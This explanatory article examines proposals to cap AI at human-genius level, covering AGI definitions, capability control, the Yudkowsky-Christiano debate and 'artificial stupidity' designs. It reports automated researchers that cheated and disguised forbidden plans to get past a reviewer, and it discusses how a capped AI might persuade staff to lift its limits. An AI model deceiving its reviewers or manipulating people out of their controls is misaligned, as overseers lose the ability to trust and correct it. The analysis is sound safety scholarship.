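# Capping AI at Human-Genius Level as a Safety Measure

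## What it means to cap an AI at human level

A genius-level cap is a proposed safety limit under which developers would keep an artificial intelligence (AI) system from surpassing the most capable humans. Its supporters reason that if such a system went wrong, people could still stop it and repair the damage.

A short forum post, *Could you tell me what’s wrong with this?*, presents the idea in nearly its simplest form. It proposes building a genius-level AI to work out how to make later AIs safe, barring it from changing parts of its own code, limiting its computing power, and putting it to sleep after a few years at most. The whole proposal depends on the term "genius level" (other writers say "human level"), which is clear enough when applied to a person but much less clear when applied to a machine.

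### AGI and human-level AI

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do a very wide range of intellectual tasks, usually judged by comparison with people. According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the term caught on around the turn of the century among computer scientists who thought their field had narrowed to single tasks such as chess and wanted to return to its older, broader goal. In 1970, for example, the computer scientist Marvin Minsky had predicted machines that would read Shakespeare and grease a car. Because robots continued to struggle with physical tasks such as handling doorknobs and laundry, AGI gradually came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, roughly those a person can do at a computer with an internet connection.

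Current definitions still differ on whether to measure economic work or mental ability. OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead requires an AI to match or exceed a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill in them. It leaves out physical skill and specialised job knowledge. It also doesn't accept earnings as evidence of general intelligence, since the iPhone has earned billions and has no general intelligence.

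Human-level AI is AI said to match human ability overall. Many writers use the phrase interchangeably with AGI, and some reject the assumption behind both terms that human intelligence is general. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that general intelligence does not exist in people or machines because abilities trade off against each other, as in young children, who learn quickly and flexibly but plan badly. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) similarly objects to using a well-educated adult as the benchmark, arguing that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way. It proposes measuring how quickly a system adapts to new tasks instead.

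### Which human, and at what price

Even if the comparison with people is sound, it matters a great deal which people are chosen. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay against building AGI, distinguishes between systems that perform at the average human level, systems that perform most tasks at expert level, and "full" AGI, which does roughly all human intellectual tasks at or beyond expert level without help. A cap at the level of the average adult would be far stricter than one at the level of the best expert. It would also defeat the purpose of the forum post's proposal, which is to have an AI that can make progress on a research problem that very clever people find hard.

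Researchers at Google DeepMind, led by Meredith Ringel Morris, proposed a finer scale. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) describes a "Competent" system as performing at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "Expert" system at the 90th, and a "Virtuoso" at the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. A genius-level cap would have to sit somewhere between the last two. That band is narrow enough that two papers using the scale classify AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, differently. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* calls it a Virtuoso within its one domain, while *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) calls it superhuman at Go and not competent at anything else. Scientific judgement and persuasion have much less than Go in the way of rules, scores and ranked players, so the line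 will presumably be harder to draw there.

It is also unclear whether "human-genius level" means the ability of one genius or the combined abilities of several. The forum post imagines Turing, Von Neumann, Newton and others "all rolled into one", a combination no person has ever had. Hendrycks and colleagues set their standard at what well-educated individuals can often do, and they explicitly exclude a superhuman aggregate of everybody's knowledge and skills. By that standard, the post's AI would already be past human level, even if it never had a thought that Newton or Turing could not have had.

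Whether an AI counts as human-level also depends on cost. AI Impacts (2014), a research project on the future of AI, distinguishes an AI that can reproduce human work at any cost and speed from one that can replace a human worker because it is as cheap and fits the same situations. A machine that does everything a person does for ten billion dollars a year is human-level only in the first sense. That sense is the relevant one for whether an AI might acquire resources by illicit means. The second matters for jobs, very fast economic growth, and AI research that speeds itself up. It also matters for a cap, because a developer who can run one genius-level AI for the price of a salary can probably run thousands.

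All these definitions set a minimum that a machine must reach, though, and a cap needs a maximum. The 2016 and 2022 Expert Surveys on Progress in AI, for example, defined "high-level machine intelligence" as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts points out that the first machine at least as good as a human at every mental skill will therefore be much better at many of them, and may look "very super-human". A looser definition could require only that the machine be competitive with a human overall, better at some things and worse at others. But then a microscope might qualify, since companies will pay more for some microscopes than for a worker.

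A strict ceiling of "no better than a human at anything" is too restrictive, because it rules out even a pocket calculator. A system can also fall short of human level in some abilities while far exceeding it in others. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the systems tested in 2025 do not pass as well-educated adults, because the test requires parity on every ability, each measured separately, and the systems' abilities are uneven. The main objection to the cap is based on this unevenness, which may mean that "human level" does not identify a point at which to stop.

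### Three forms of superintelligence

Superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds humans in virtually all domains. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom divided it into three forms. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, illustrates them with a baker, who can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better cakes.

- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. Think of a baker who turns out an ordinary cake in seconds.
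- A collective superintelligence consists of a large number of smaller intellects whose joint performance, in the definition given by EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence*, "vastly outstrips" that of any current cognitive system. Here the picture is an enormous, well-run bakery full of ordinary bakers.
- A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do, without needing to be faster. This baker makes cakes that nobody else could make in any amount of time. Bostrom's own comparison is the gap between humans and other animals.

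A cap of "no smarter than a genius" most naturally limits the quality of an AI's thinking, and it can leave speed and the number of copies unrestricted. A program no cleverer than Newton but running at 100 times human speed would do a century of thinking in a year. *Keep the Future Human* treats many AGIs running at that speed, each more capable than the top human expert, as a "bare baseline" for what to expect. Bostrom expects such speed because electronic components run about ten million times faster than neurons and because people can copy a program, including its skills, as often as they like. The copies could also share a goal, which would spare them much of the quarrelling that slows human organisations.

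A cap on quality alone would still limit what an AI could do. In *Superintelligence 5*'s example of looking up a fact online, someone running at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side find it only a little sooner. Pollock's reading notes, *Superintelligence*, quote Bostrom on a harder class of problem, with many interlocking parts and no steps that anyone can check separately, which a loose crowd of lesser minds may never solve. But Bostrom adds that each form of superintelligence could eventually produce the other two. A large, fast population of artificial geniuses could do AI research that might lead to quality superintelligence, so a cap on quality alone would hold only as long as nobody used such a population to build a more intelligent AI.

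A thousand copies of a genius-level AI might not produce a thousand times the output of one. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 5*, one commenter claimed that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, and concluded that adding scientists now achieves almost nothing. Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. The figure comes from the commenter's own count, which was not online, so it is only weak evidence that extra copies would add less.

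### Limiting abilities and shaping aims

A genius-level cap belongs to a wider family of methods. Capability control makes an AI safer by limiting what it can do. The alternative, which Bostrom calls motivation selection, works on what the AI aims at. A commenter under *Superintelligence 13*, the same reading group's guide to this part of the book, derives the split from how any agent acts: it has a goal, it works out what will achieve the goal, and it does that. Anyone who wants different behaviour can change the goal or interfere with the working-out. (There is also the option of leaving the agent as it is and changing the world around it, so that cooperation pays. Bostrom calls these incentive methods and files them under capability control.)

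The cap is meant to limit the harm if an AI's aims turn out bad, rather than to give it good aims. This goal is modest, which is why the forum post offers the plan as a backup for a world in which people learn to build AGI before they learn to make it safe.

People easily confuse a cap with containment, another kind of capability control. Containment restricts an AI's effect on the world while people develop and test it, for example by keeping it on an isolated computer with a few monitored channels in and out. Bostrom calls this "boxing", and he calls limiting the abilities themselves "stunting", which includes capping. A developer could isolate an AI without limiting its intelligence, give a capped AI internet access, or use a cap and containment together. Both can also be combined with what Bostrom calls "tripwires", tests that run without the AI's knowledge and shut it down if it crosses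 some line.

Bostrom thought stunting would be hard to get right, because an AI weak enough to be safe may be too weak to be useful. *Superintelligence 13* adds that an unconstrained AI may overtake a controlled one as soon as another developer is less careful. On that view, capability control, like a slowdown in research, helps while people look for something better but is not a solution by itself. The guide also says this view could be too pessimistic, since a controlled AI might help people reach a more stable situation.

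### What a cap could apply to

A rule that forbids an AI to exceed human level has to limit something that developers can set or measure. There are three candidates.

Resources are the easiest to count. Developers can restrict an AI's compute (the amount of calculation used to train or run it), memory, or running time, as the forum post suggests. There is some evidence that compute is a rough proxy for capability. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two 2024 studies in which a variety of AI capabilities correlated highly with the compute used for initial training. But the correlation does not show how much compute corresponds to a genius.

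The second candidate is an overall score. Hendrycks and colleagues propose one adapted from the tests psychologists use on people. They divide cognition into ten areas, including mathematics, visual processing and storing new memories. Each area is worth up to 10 points, and a total of 100% means AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and its GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 earned full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but none for storing new memories. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total could mislead, because an AI that scored 90% but couldn't store long-term memories would in effect have amnesia.

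This score has a worse problem as the basis for a cap. Marks in each area stop at 10, so a system somewhat better than an educated adult at mathematics gets the same mark as one better than every living mathematician. The score measures how much of the human range an AI covers. It was never meant to detect an AI exceeding that range, which is what a genius-level cap is supposed to prevent.

The remaining option is to limit particular abilities and let the others improve. Hendrycks and colleagues list several kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI, including "Pandemic AI", which can engineer and produce new pathogens able to cause a pandemic, and "Cyberwarfare AI", which can plan and carry out complex attacks on power grids or financial systems. Neither needs to be good at everything. Limiting such an ability would target the danger directly, however capable the system is in other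 areas. The drawback is that somebody has to list the dangerous abilities, and any ability missing from the list would not be limited.

Disagreement about the cap is mainly about three questions. The first is how uneven AI abilities are, and whether one number can summarize them. The second is whether developers can set a ceiling before they know what a system will be able to do, and then enforce it. The third is whether, if a genius-level AI failed, people would notice, stop it and repair the harm without permanently losing control or most of what they value.

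## The case for a genius-level cap

*Could you tell me what's wrong with this?* was posted in 2014 or later (one reply cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence*) on LessWrong, an online forum where AI risk is a common topic. Its author could not find a flaw in the plan for a genius-level cap, suspected that they knew too little to see one, and asked others to point it out. The post is still a good place to start because it contains most of the steps that a more careful defence of the cap would need.

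Forum members called an AI "Friendly AI" if it was safe for humanity because it had the right goals. Most researchers now speak of alignment, which means getting an AI to pursue the goals people want it to pursue. The post responds to a suggested shortcut, which was to build an AGI and have it work out how to make a Friendly AI. Nobody can predict what a very capable AI will do to achieve such a goal, so the post proposes an AI weak enough for people to survive its mistakes. Limits on its code and computing power are meant to stop it from repeatedly making itself smarter. After it had run for a few years and been put to sleep, developers would study what it had done and start a corrected version that knew about its predecessor's work. They would repeat this until the problem was solved, and then wake the earlier versions.

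### The premises

Laid out as an argument, the plan needs four things to be true:

1. The harm an AI can do grows with its advantage over the people who would have to stop it.
2. A large group of intelligent people with plenty of resources can defeat a single genius, even if the genius does a fair amount of damage first.
3. Developers can hold the AI at genius level.
4. An AI at that level can still make progress on alignment that people could not make in time by themselves.

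A commenter once raised this idea about harm with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and one of the earliest writers on AI risk, calling it "AGI throttling". If intelligence can be measured, and the risk of catastrophe rises with it, then whoever controls an AI's level of intelligence indirectly controls the risk. The commenter asked whether anyone could build an AGI and set it explicitly at human level.

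Suppose an AI of intelligence *I* can do at most *f(I)* harm, and *f* never falls as *I* rises. Then capping *I* at *L* caps the harm at *f(L)*. But the commenter assumed only a correlation between intelligence and risk, which is too weak to guarantee this bound because it allows exceptions. For example, a mediocre AI that runs a power grid could be more dangerous than a brilliant one on an isolated computer. The bound holds only if intelligence limits the worst-case harm when the AI's access to the world is held fixed.

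The main benefit of a cap, if it held, is that people would get more than one attempt at alignment. Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* (MIRI, first published in 2022) that most of the danger comes from having to get alignment right the first time anyone runs an AI able to kill everybody. He thinks that with unlimited retries, people would work out within a century which ideas were sound. The forum post's cycle of running, stopping, inspecting and restarting is ordinary trial and error, and the cap would let people survive the errors.

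Yudkowsky doubts that the lessons would carry over, because some problems, such as an AI that behaves well to fool its overseers, may first appear in systems that are already dangerous, and a fix that works on a weak system may fail on a strong one. Paul Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, accepts that there is only one critical try but thinks people can learn a good deal before it. He argues that researchers can deliberately produce that kind of deception in weaker systems and study it there. If he is right, a capped AI would be valuable for experiments even if it did no research itself.

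AI is unlikely to stop improving at genius level unless developers hold it there. Yudkowsky gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that surpassed everything people had learned about Go after about a day of playing against itself. Christiano, who disagrees with Yudkowsky about a great deal, also expects no strong technical obstacle around human level, and little time between weak systems and very strong ones.

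### Why the AI gets a time limit

The time limit restricts how much skill the AI can accumulate, which a cap on intelligence does not do. Intelligence is how well a mind learns and reasons, while skill is what it has already learned. An AI could stay exactly as intelligent as Newton for 20 years and still become far more skilled than Newton ever was. The post gives the example of the Japanese swordsman Miyamoto Musashi, who at his peak would have easily beaten his younger self, although both had the same talent. Putting the AI to sleep and starting a fresh version resets its skill.

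A limit in calendar years only works for an AI that thinks at roughly human speed. A much faster one could fit centuries of practice into the same period, so the limit would have to be set in computation instead. The reset is also incomplete, because developers have to tell each new version what the last one did for the work to progress. Each version therefore starts with some of its predecessor's expertise, and after enough rounds a new version might be nearly as well prepared as an AI that had never been reset.

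The post gives two reasons to expect a genius-level computer to succeed at a problem on which several human geniuses are already stuck: it would have fewer biases, and it could build up much more relevant expertise. But accumulated expertise is also the reason for switching it off, so a shorter run makes the AI safer while removing part of its advantage over a human researcher. The post does not resolve this tension. One could reply that alignment research and fighting people require different skills, and that only the fighting skill needs a limit, but that would mean capping particular abilities rather than general intelligence.

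The author also worries that the problem may be too hard for anyone now alive. Solving it may take a person who is one in a hundred billion, while the people working on it are one in ten thousand. Setting the cap at the highest level a human could conceivably reach would address that worry, but people would face a stronger opponent if something went wrong.

### What readers of the post objected to

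One reader replied that the sleep rule is either unnecessary or unreliable. If developers know how to give an AI the goal of solving Friendly AI, they do not need to make it sleep. If they make a dangerous mistake in specifying that goal, it is unclear how much safety the rule would add. The author answered that the limits are meant to guard against such mistakes. This reply seems to be about limits in general, and it is persuasive when the limit comes from outside, for example when a person cuts the power. But the author had also suggested writing the willingness to sleep into the AI's own goals, and a developer who gets one goal wrong could get that one wrong too.

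The same reader thought the plan was close to circular. A Friendly AI would itself design improved successors, so specifying "solve Friendly AI" precisely would take most of the knowledge needed to build one. This objection is somewhat weaker now, because developers no longer have to specify a goal that precisely. In both of the 2026 experiments described below, researchers gave a language model a written brief and let it start work. A model that accepts such a brief may not keep to it under all conditions, which is still an alignment problem, but the brief itself is easy to write.

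A third complaint was that a less careful developer might reach superintelligence first. The author had partly anticipated this, since the plan is only a backup for a world where somebody would otherwise build an AGI on the assumption that it would love us. In that world, the capped AI has to finish its research before an uncapped rival appears, so its usefulness matters as much as its safety.

### Too weak to help, or too strong to control

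Yudkowsky calls this the "safe-but-useless" tradeoff. In the MIRI essay, he writes that a sponge is very safe, but building one does not stop another laboratory from destroying the world six months later.

He argues that knowledge and computer chips spread, so within a few years of the first AI that could destroy the world, several other groups will be able to build one. The first group therefore has to use its AI for something big enough to prevent that, which he calls a "pivotal" use. His example is destroying all the world's GPUs, the processors on which AI runs. (He does not recommend this, and picked it as a slight overestimate of the power required.) People cannot do anything like this today, so the AI would have to find a way that they had not. An AI that can do that is no longer weak enough to be safe, so he concludes that "there are no pivotal weak uses."

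This poses a dilemma for the genius-level cap, because an AI weak enough for people to beat is too weak to change the situation, and people may not be able to beat one strong enough to change it. Nor does Yudkowsky expect an AI to design a solution. In a 2013 discussion recorded in Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy*, he said that it might be possible to get a Friendly AI out of a powerful AI of arbitrary construction, but that he did not know how this would work and was not counting on it.

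The argument's weak point is its claim that no safe pivotal use exists. Yudkowsky supports this claim by arguing that no one has named such a use and that stopping every other AI project takes a lot of power. Neither point rules out reducing the risk through many smaller contributions, which is the basis of Christiano's objection. He thinks the search for a single decisive act is misguided, and that aligned AI systems could lower the risk by advancing alignment research, demonstrating convincingly that unaligned AI is dangerous, and using up opportunities that an unaligned AI would otherwise have exploited to grow.

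Christiano also expects AI to become useful for alignment well before it becomes catastrophically dangerous. Systems will first help in small ways, by suggesting ideas, spotting problems with them and proposing changes. By the time they can double the pace of AI research in general, they should also be able to speed up alignment research greatly. He grants that this does not remove the problem, because if humans fail to solve alignment, there is no obvious reason to think AI systems will succeed.

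This reply fits a genius-level cap quite well, because much of the help Christiano has in mind would come from AI being fast and cheap, and would not require it to understand things no human could. He originally went further, writing that such systems would make human work on alignment obsolete before they had a superhuman understanding of much of the world. He withdrew that claim after a commenter objected, but still expected the AI contribution to be large compared with the human one. He now describes people and AI systems with different strengths building on each other's work, a more modest hope than the forum post's, in which the AI solves the problem.

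Even if there is a period when AI is useful and not yet too dangerous, developers still have to stop during it. A commenter under *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* expects gradual improvement followed by a jump, and thinks the hard part is stopping at a system that can do research on its own but is not yet much more competent than people. The cap is an attempt to do that. How long the period lasts depends partly on which abilities arrive first. Yudkowsky expects an AI capable of a pivotal act to be very good at manipulating people too. Christiano thinks minds with a human-like mix of abilities would become superhuman at research and at persuasion around the same time, and either could come first. He thinks developers can make research more likely to come first by training AI mainly on research and giving it research tools.

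### Whether people can check the work

An obvious answer to the dilemma is for the AI to propose its ideas instead of acting on them, so that people can check them before anyone uses them.

Christiano argues from experience that in almost every field of research and development, verifying a solution is much easier than coming up with it. Yudkowsky replies, in effect, that the useful cases are the exceptions. He argues that if people can foresee every effect of an AI's plan, the AI is much weaker than people in that area, and the plan will not contain anything they badly needed. He adds that nobody could guarantee they had foreseen every effect of a plan made by an equally intelligent human who was trying to fool them. This implies that holding an AI at human level would not by itself make its work safe to accept.

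Both can be right about different kinds of proposal. A mathematical proof can be very hard to find and still easy to check line by line. A claim that some training method will keep a more intelligent AI honest for years can't be checked that way, because it is a prediction about a system nobody has built. Christiano's own list of unsolved difficulties includes similar cases. An AI might tamper with the sensors people rely on in ways they could not recognise even after examining the plan for a very long time, and some harmful actions have no visible consequences for many years.

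The checking can also fail when the AI is not trying to fool anybody. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues, considers a project that seems to succeed and in which the AI does not sabotage the work. Alignment research includes many fuzzy tasks with no clear test of success. People supervise such tasks badly, so the results could look convincing and still contain systematic errors that neither the people nor the AI systems notice. The developers would then go ahead with a more powerful AI, wrongly believing they had aligned it. A genius-level cap offers little protection here, because human geniuses make honest mistakes too and the harm would come from the next AI, which has no cap.

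### An AI that can see its score

By 2026, researchers could test some of this because they had AI systems that could carry out research projects with little help. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had such systems work on alignment. Chen and Kirchner did the work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and built their automated researchers from Claude Opus 4.8.

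They picked ten known failures of language models, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), power seeking and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five automated researchers worked in parallel to train it out of a small, freely available model. Each researcher read the literature and the others' results, proposed a training method, and wrote it up before seeing how well it worked. Another copy of Claude checked the code for shortcuts, such as using test questions or copying answers from a stronger model. The researcher then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and received a score from a separate program. It repeated this process for up to 48 hours.

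The score measures how much of the possible improvement a method achieves. On each test it is

(score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before).

A model that improves from 60% to 80% closes half the gap to 100% and scores 0.5. Chen and colleagues combined three to five tests per failure with a geometric mean, so a method that scored zero on one test scored zero for that failure, however well it did on the others. They also excluded methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

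The automated researchers made progress on all ten failures. Their top method for each failure also beat the untrained model on a test they had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas for seven of the failures from 28 human researchers, who had an average of 2.5 years in AI safety. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Starting the automated researchers from a human idea did not improve their results.

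This comparison favors the AI. The human researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea but could not test and revise it, whereas the automated result is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, some of which will have benefited from luck. The humans produced an idea that scored above zero and left the model's other abilities intact for only four of the seven failures. Chen and colleagues see the comparison as a case for dividing the work rather than as a direct contest. People would choose the tests, AI would search for methods, and people would refine what it finds. An automated researcher costs about $4 an hour and a human one $150, so this saves a lot of money even if the human would have done as well with more tries.

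One smaller experiment comes closer to the forum post's idea of a limited AI making a more capable one safe. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8 that was slightly more capable than itself (158 against 156 on a general capability index). In about 60 hours, it tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set, with only about 2,400 examples, brought the model to 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. That is impressive for so little data, but the early version had already had some alignment training, the capability gap between the two models was small, and Sonnet 5 was improving the model on the same kind of audit that measured the result.

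Chen and colleagues found that the automated researchers cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of the cheating was minor, such as resubmitting the same method in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight cases the AI tried to get a forbidden plan past the reviewer by disguising it. None of these attempts produced a winning method, but they show on a small scale how the forum post's plan might go wrong, with an AI working on the assigned problem while also trying to deceive its supervisor.

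### An AI that has to judge for itself

A published test with a score helps researchers a great deal, but much of alignment has no such test. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested how an AI agent does without one. They found two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave the agent the central question of each. One question was about describing and controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data a model receives has drifted away from its training data. Because the papers were not public, the agent could not look up the answers. The researchers who had written each paper then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

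The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that had done so well when it had a score to aim at. It had six days, $3,000 of credit for running the model, more for experiments, and full web access. The original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agent handled the engineering well. It reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. This surprised the research team. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction beforehand had expected it to get stuck in errors it could not fix. Its first hypotheses were also much like those of the human researchers, but it dropped them after small, weak tests. On the personas question, it had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Automated reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later named, but the agent responded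 by adding caveats when it needed to rethink the study. It finished both projects with more than half of its model budget unspent.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work and had their own approach to defend. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software, and saw nearly all the same failures. They plan further runs with newer models, including Claude Opus 5, and the result may not hold for those. For now, it suggests that how useful an AI is as a researcher depends heavily on whether somebody has already turned the problem into a test.

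That is a problem for the forum post, whose AI has to solve alignment as a whole. People can test for sycophancy, but they have no test for whether a future superintelligence will stay under control, and Chen and colleagues say their method cannot address unknown or rare failures. The two experiments also had unusually good ways to check the AI's work. In one, the tests existed before the AI started, and in the other, the graders had spent months on the question they were grading. Nobody checking a truly new solution to alignment would have either advantage.

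Neither experiment tests a genius-level cap directly. The experiments limited time, money, data and permitted methods, but not the intelligence of the AI, Opus 4.8. Its research judgement was also far from genius level, since it could run hundreds of experiments but couldn't tell when a hypothesis deserved a second try. An AI with Turing's research judgement might do much better on the open-ended questions, but it might also be much harder to stop. To test the premise, researchers would have to measure both the quality of an AI's research and how hard it is to stop, whereas these experiments measured only the quality of the research.

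## Designs that hold an AI to human limits

People read slowly, forget most of what they read, and can keep only a few things in mind at once. One way to keep an AI near human level would be to give it the same limits. Developers could do this through what Bostrom calls stunting, by running the AI on slow hardware or with little memory, or by restricting the information it receives. They have to choose the amount carefully, because an AI stunted too little may be clever enough to find a way to make itself more intelligent.

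In *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, computer scientists Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018) survey the limits of human thought, try to quantify them, and recommend limits for an AGI. They call an AI "artificially stupid" at a task if its designers have deliberately restricted it to match a human's ability. They want an AGI to be no more capable than an average person, which is a lower cap than genius level.

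Designers already do something similar for other reasons. In 1950, Alan Turing pointed out that a machine trying to pass as a person would have to get some sums wrong. Video game designers make enemies miss their first shot so that the player notices the attack, and Google made its telephone assistant, Duplex, say "uh" occasionally. But these designs only hide what the systems can do, since a game character that misses on purpose could still have hit its target. A safety measure has to make the AI unable to do better, which is why Trazzi and Yampolskiy start with the hardware.

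### How much computing a brain does

The brain has about 100 billion neurons, each with about 5,000 synapses (connections), or 5 × 10¹⁴ synapses in total. If each synapse stores one bit, the brain can store less than 10¹⁵ bits, the figure Trazzi and Yampolskiy take as their upper estimate. For processing, they use Bostrom's upper estimate of 10¹⁷ operations a second.

Both figures are very rough. Some synapses can store more than one bit by transmitting at different strengths, and synapses aren't fully independent. *Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2020), a shorter version of the paper, also gives an estimate of 100 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second) for everything a brain does. That is 10¹⁴ instructions a second, a thousandth of Bostrom's figure.

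This gap matters because an upper estimate for the brain is a loose limit for a machine. If the lower figure is right, an AI allowed 10¹⁷ operations a second has the processing power of a thousand brains. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda, says that one method of supervising AI would benefit from a lower bound on the supervisor's abilities and an upper bound on the AI's. It also suggests using such bounds to judge whether an AI has enough computing power to be "prepotent", roughly meaning able to transform the world in ways humanity could not stop. It favors deriving the human bounds from the particular mental processes a person is using, if cognitive science can identify them, rather than from the whole brain.

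### The limits on memory and speed

Trazzi and Yampolskiy recommend giving an AGI far less storage than the brain has. They cite Turing's guess that 10⁷ bits might be enough for a machine to hold a convincing conversation, and argue that an AGI could store information much more concisely than a brain. They estimate that 10¹⁵ bits of storage cost no more than about $50,000 in 2017, so cost would not keep an AI below the brain's capacity.

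They consider anything above 10 Gb unsafe because the AI could then keep an offline copy of Wikipedia, and they think direct access to all human knowledge would make it qualitatively superintelligent. The limit is imprecise, since they put the compressed text of English Wikipedia at about 12 Gb, slightly above the limit, and use "Gb" for both gigabits and gigabytes, which differ by a factor of eight.

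The reasoning behind the number is also questionable. Someone with an encyclopedia on their phone is not superintelligent, because looking up a fact is different from understanding how it bears on a problem. The worry makes more sense for an AI that could use the whole encyclopedia as easily as a specialist uses their own field, since it might notice connections that no individual could. The 2020 version of the paper describes Wikipedia slightly more carefully, as the most complete encyclopedia of human knowledge rather than as all human knowledge, but keeps the 10 Gb limit.

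Trazzi and Yampolskiy accept that the eye might receive much more than this, up to 576 Mb in a glance, but they argue that recognising things takes very little of it. For example, an image of 75 by 50 pixels is enough to identify George W. Bush. They suggest a separate visual unit that shrinks each image before passing it on.

Working memory, which holds whatever a mind is using at the moment, gets an even tighter limit. The psychologist George Miller estimated that people can hold about seven items in working memory, give or take two. Trazzi and Yampolskiy model an AI's memory as two tapes, a long one for everything it has stored and a very short one for what it is currently thinking about. The short tape holds at most two or three pointers, each the address of something on the long tape. The AI can read from an address quickly but stores new information slowly, as people do. This limit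 is well below Miller's seven, although the AI could still draw on a lot if each pointer led to a large and well-organised body of knowledge.

Other limits slow the AI down. People need up to about 100 milliseconds to process a complex image, so the AI would have to wait as well. It would also take longer over harder choices, following a finding in psychology called Hick's law:

decision time = a + b × H

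Here *a* and *b* are constants and *H* is the entropy of the options, a measure of how uncertain the choice is. With *n* equally likely options, *H* is log₂ *n*, which is 1 bit for two options and 3 bits for eight. The part of the delay that depends on *H* is therefore three times as long with eight options as with two.

Trazzi and Yampolskiy reject the simpler design of slowing the whole machine to the speed of a brain. The brain's rhythms run at roughly 10 cycles a second, compared with about two billion for a modern processor. But the brain does a huge number of things in parallel, so they argue that an ordinary computer running at 10 cycles a second might be unable to think in real time. They suggest either measuring how often the brain's processes refresh or building a computer that is more like a brain. Even then, a speed limit would apply to each machine separately, and a developer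 could run many of them.

### Rules and built-in biases

None of these limits would hold if the AI could rent more computers online or rewrite itself. Trazzi and Yampolskiy therefore propose hard-coding a rule against the AI changing its own code, or encrypting the code to make changes harder. They also want detailed logs that the AI cannot erase, recording what it is doing and how much computing each task takes.

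Their most unusual suggestion is to build in human cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement. They list 14 that might make an AGI safer, including these:

- The planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long a plan will take, would prevent the AI from planning a successful takeover.
- Functional fixedness would make it use objects only in the usual ways, so it would not "hack" anything.
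- Status quo bias would make it prefer actions that change little, including doing nothing.
- The spotlight effect would make it overestimate how many people are watching, so it would behave much the same under light supervision as under heavy supervision.

Trazzi and Yampolskiy warn that some biases lead to irrational behaviour and that developers should add them with caution. This understates the problem, because most of the biases could also make things worse. People with the planning fallacy start projects that are too ambitious. An AI with the same bias might attempt a takeover that a more realistic AI would have rejected, and do a lot of damage while failing. Confirmation bias is on the list because it would lead the AI to keep finding reasons to help humans, but it would also lead the AI to keep finding reasons to pursue a bad aim it already had. So the biases mostly help if the AI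 starts with good aims, but a cap is supposed to protect people when it doesn't.

### Whether the AI could talk people into lifting the limits

An AI that cannot change its own code could ask a person to do it. Trazzi and Yampolskiy think this would fail, because an AI no smarter than a human would lack the "social manipulation superpowers" that Bostrom attributes to a superintelligence.

But ordinary people often talk each other into bad decisions. *Transdisciplinary AI Observatory* (Aliman, Kester and Yampolskiy, 2020) describes a fraudster who obtained about $243,000 by using software to imitate the voice of a company's chief executive. The voice was the only artificial part, and the scheme itself was well within a human criminal's ability. A human-level AI could presumably devise a similar one.

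The AI could also ask repeatedly for the cap to be lifted. If each request had a 1% chance of working and the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of 100 would succeed is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts would not be independent, since staff would warn each other after the first few, but the AI would need only one person with the right access to agree.

The claim also assumes that the AI's persuasiveness would be limited along with everything else. The design doesn't limit persuasiveness directly, and it has to be measured for each AI. For example, a one-second delay before each decision would make no difference to an AI writing emails.

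A weaker version of the claim is easier to defend. Organisations resist human manipulators reasonably well with rules, such as requiring two people to approve a payment, and similar rules might work against an AI with human-level skill. The protection would then come from the rules and the people who follow them. The rules would also have to bind the AI's owners, who may want a more capable product even if the AI doesn't encourage them.

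### Problems that Trazzi and Yampolskiy concede

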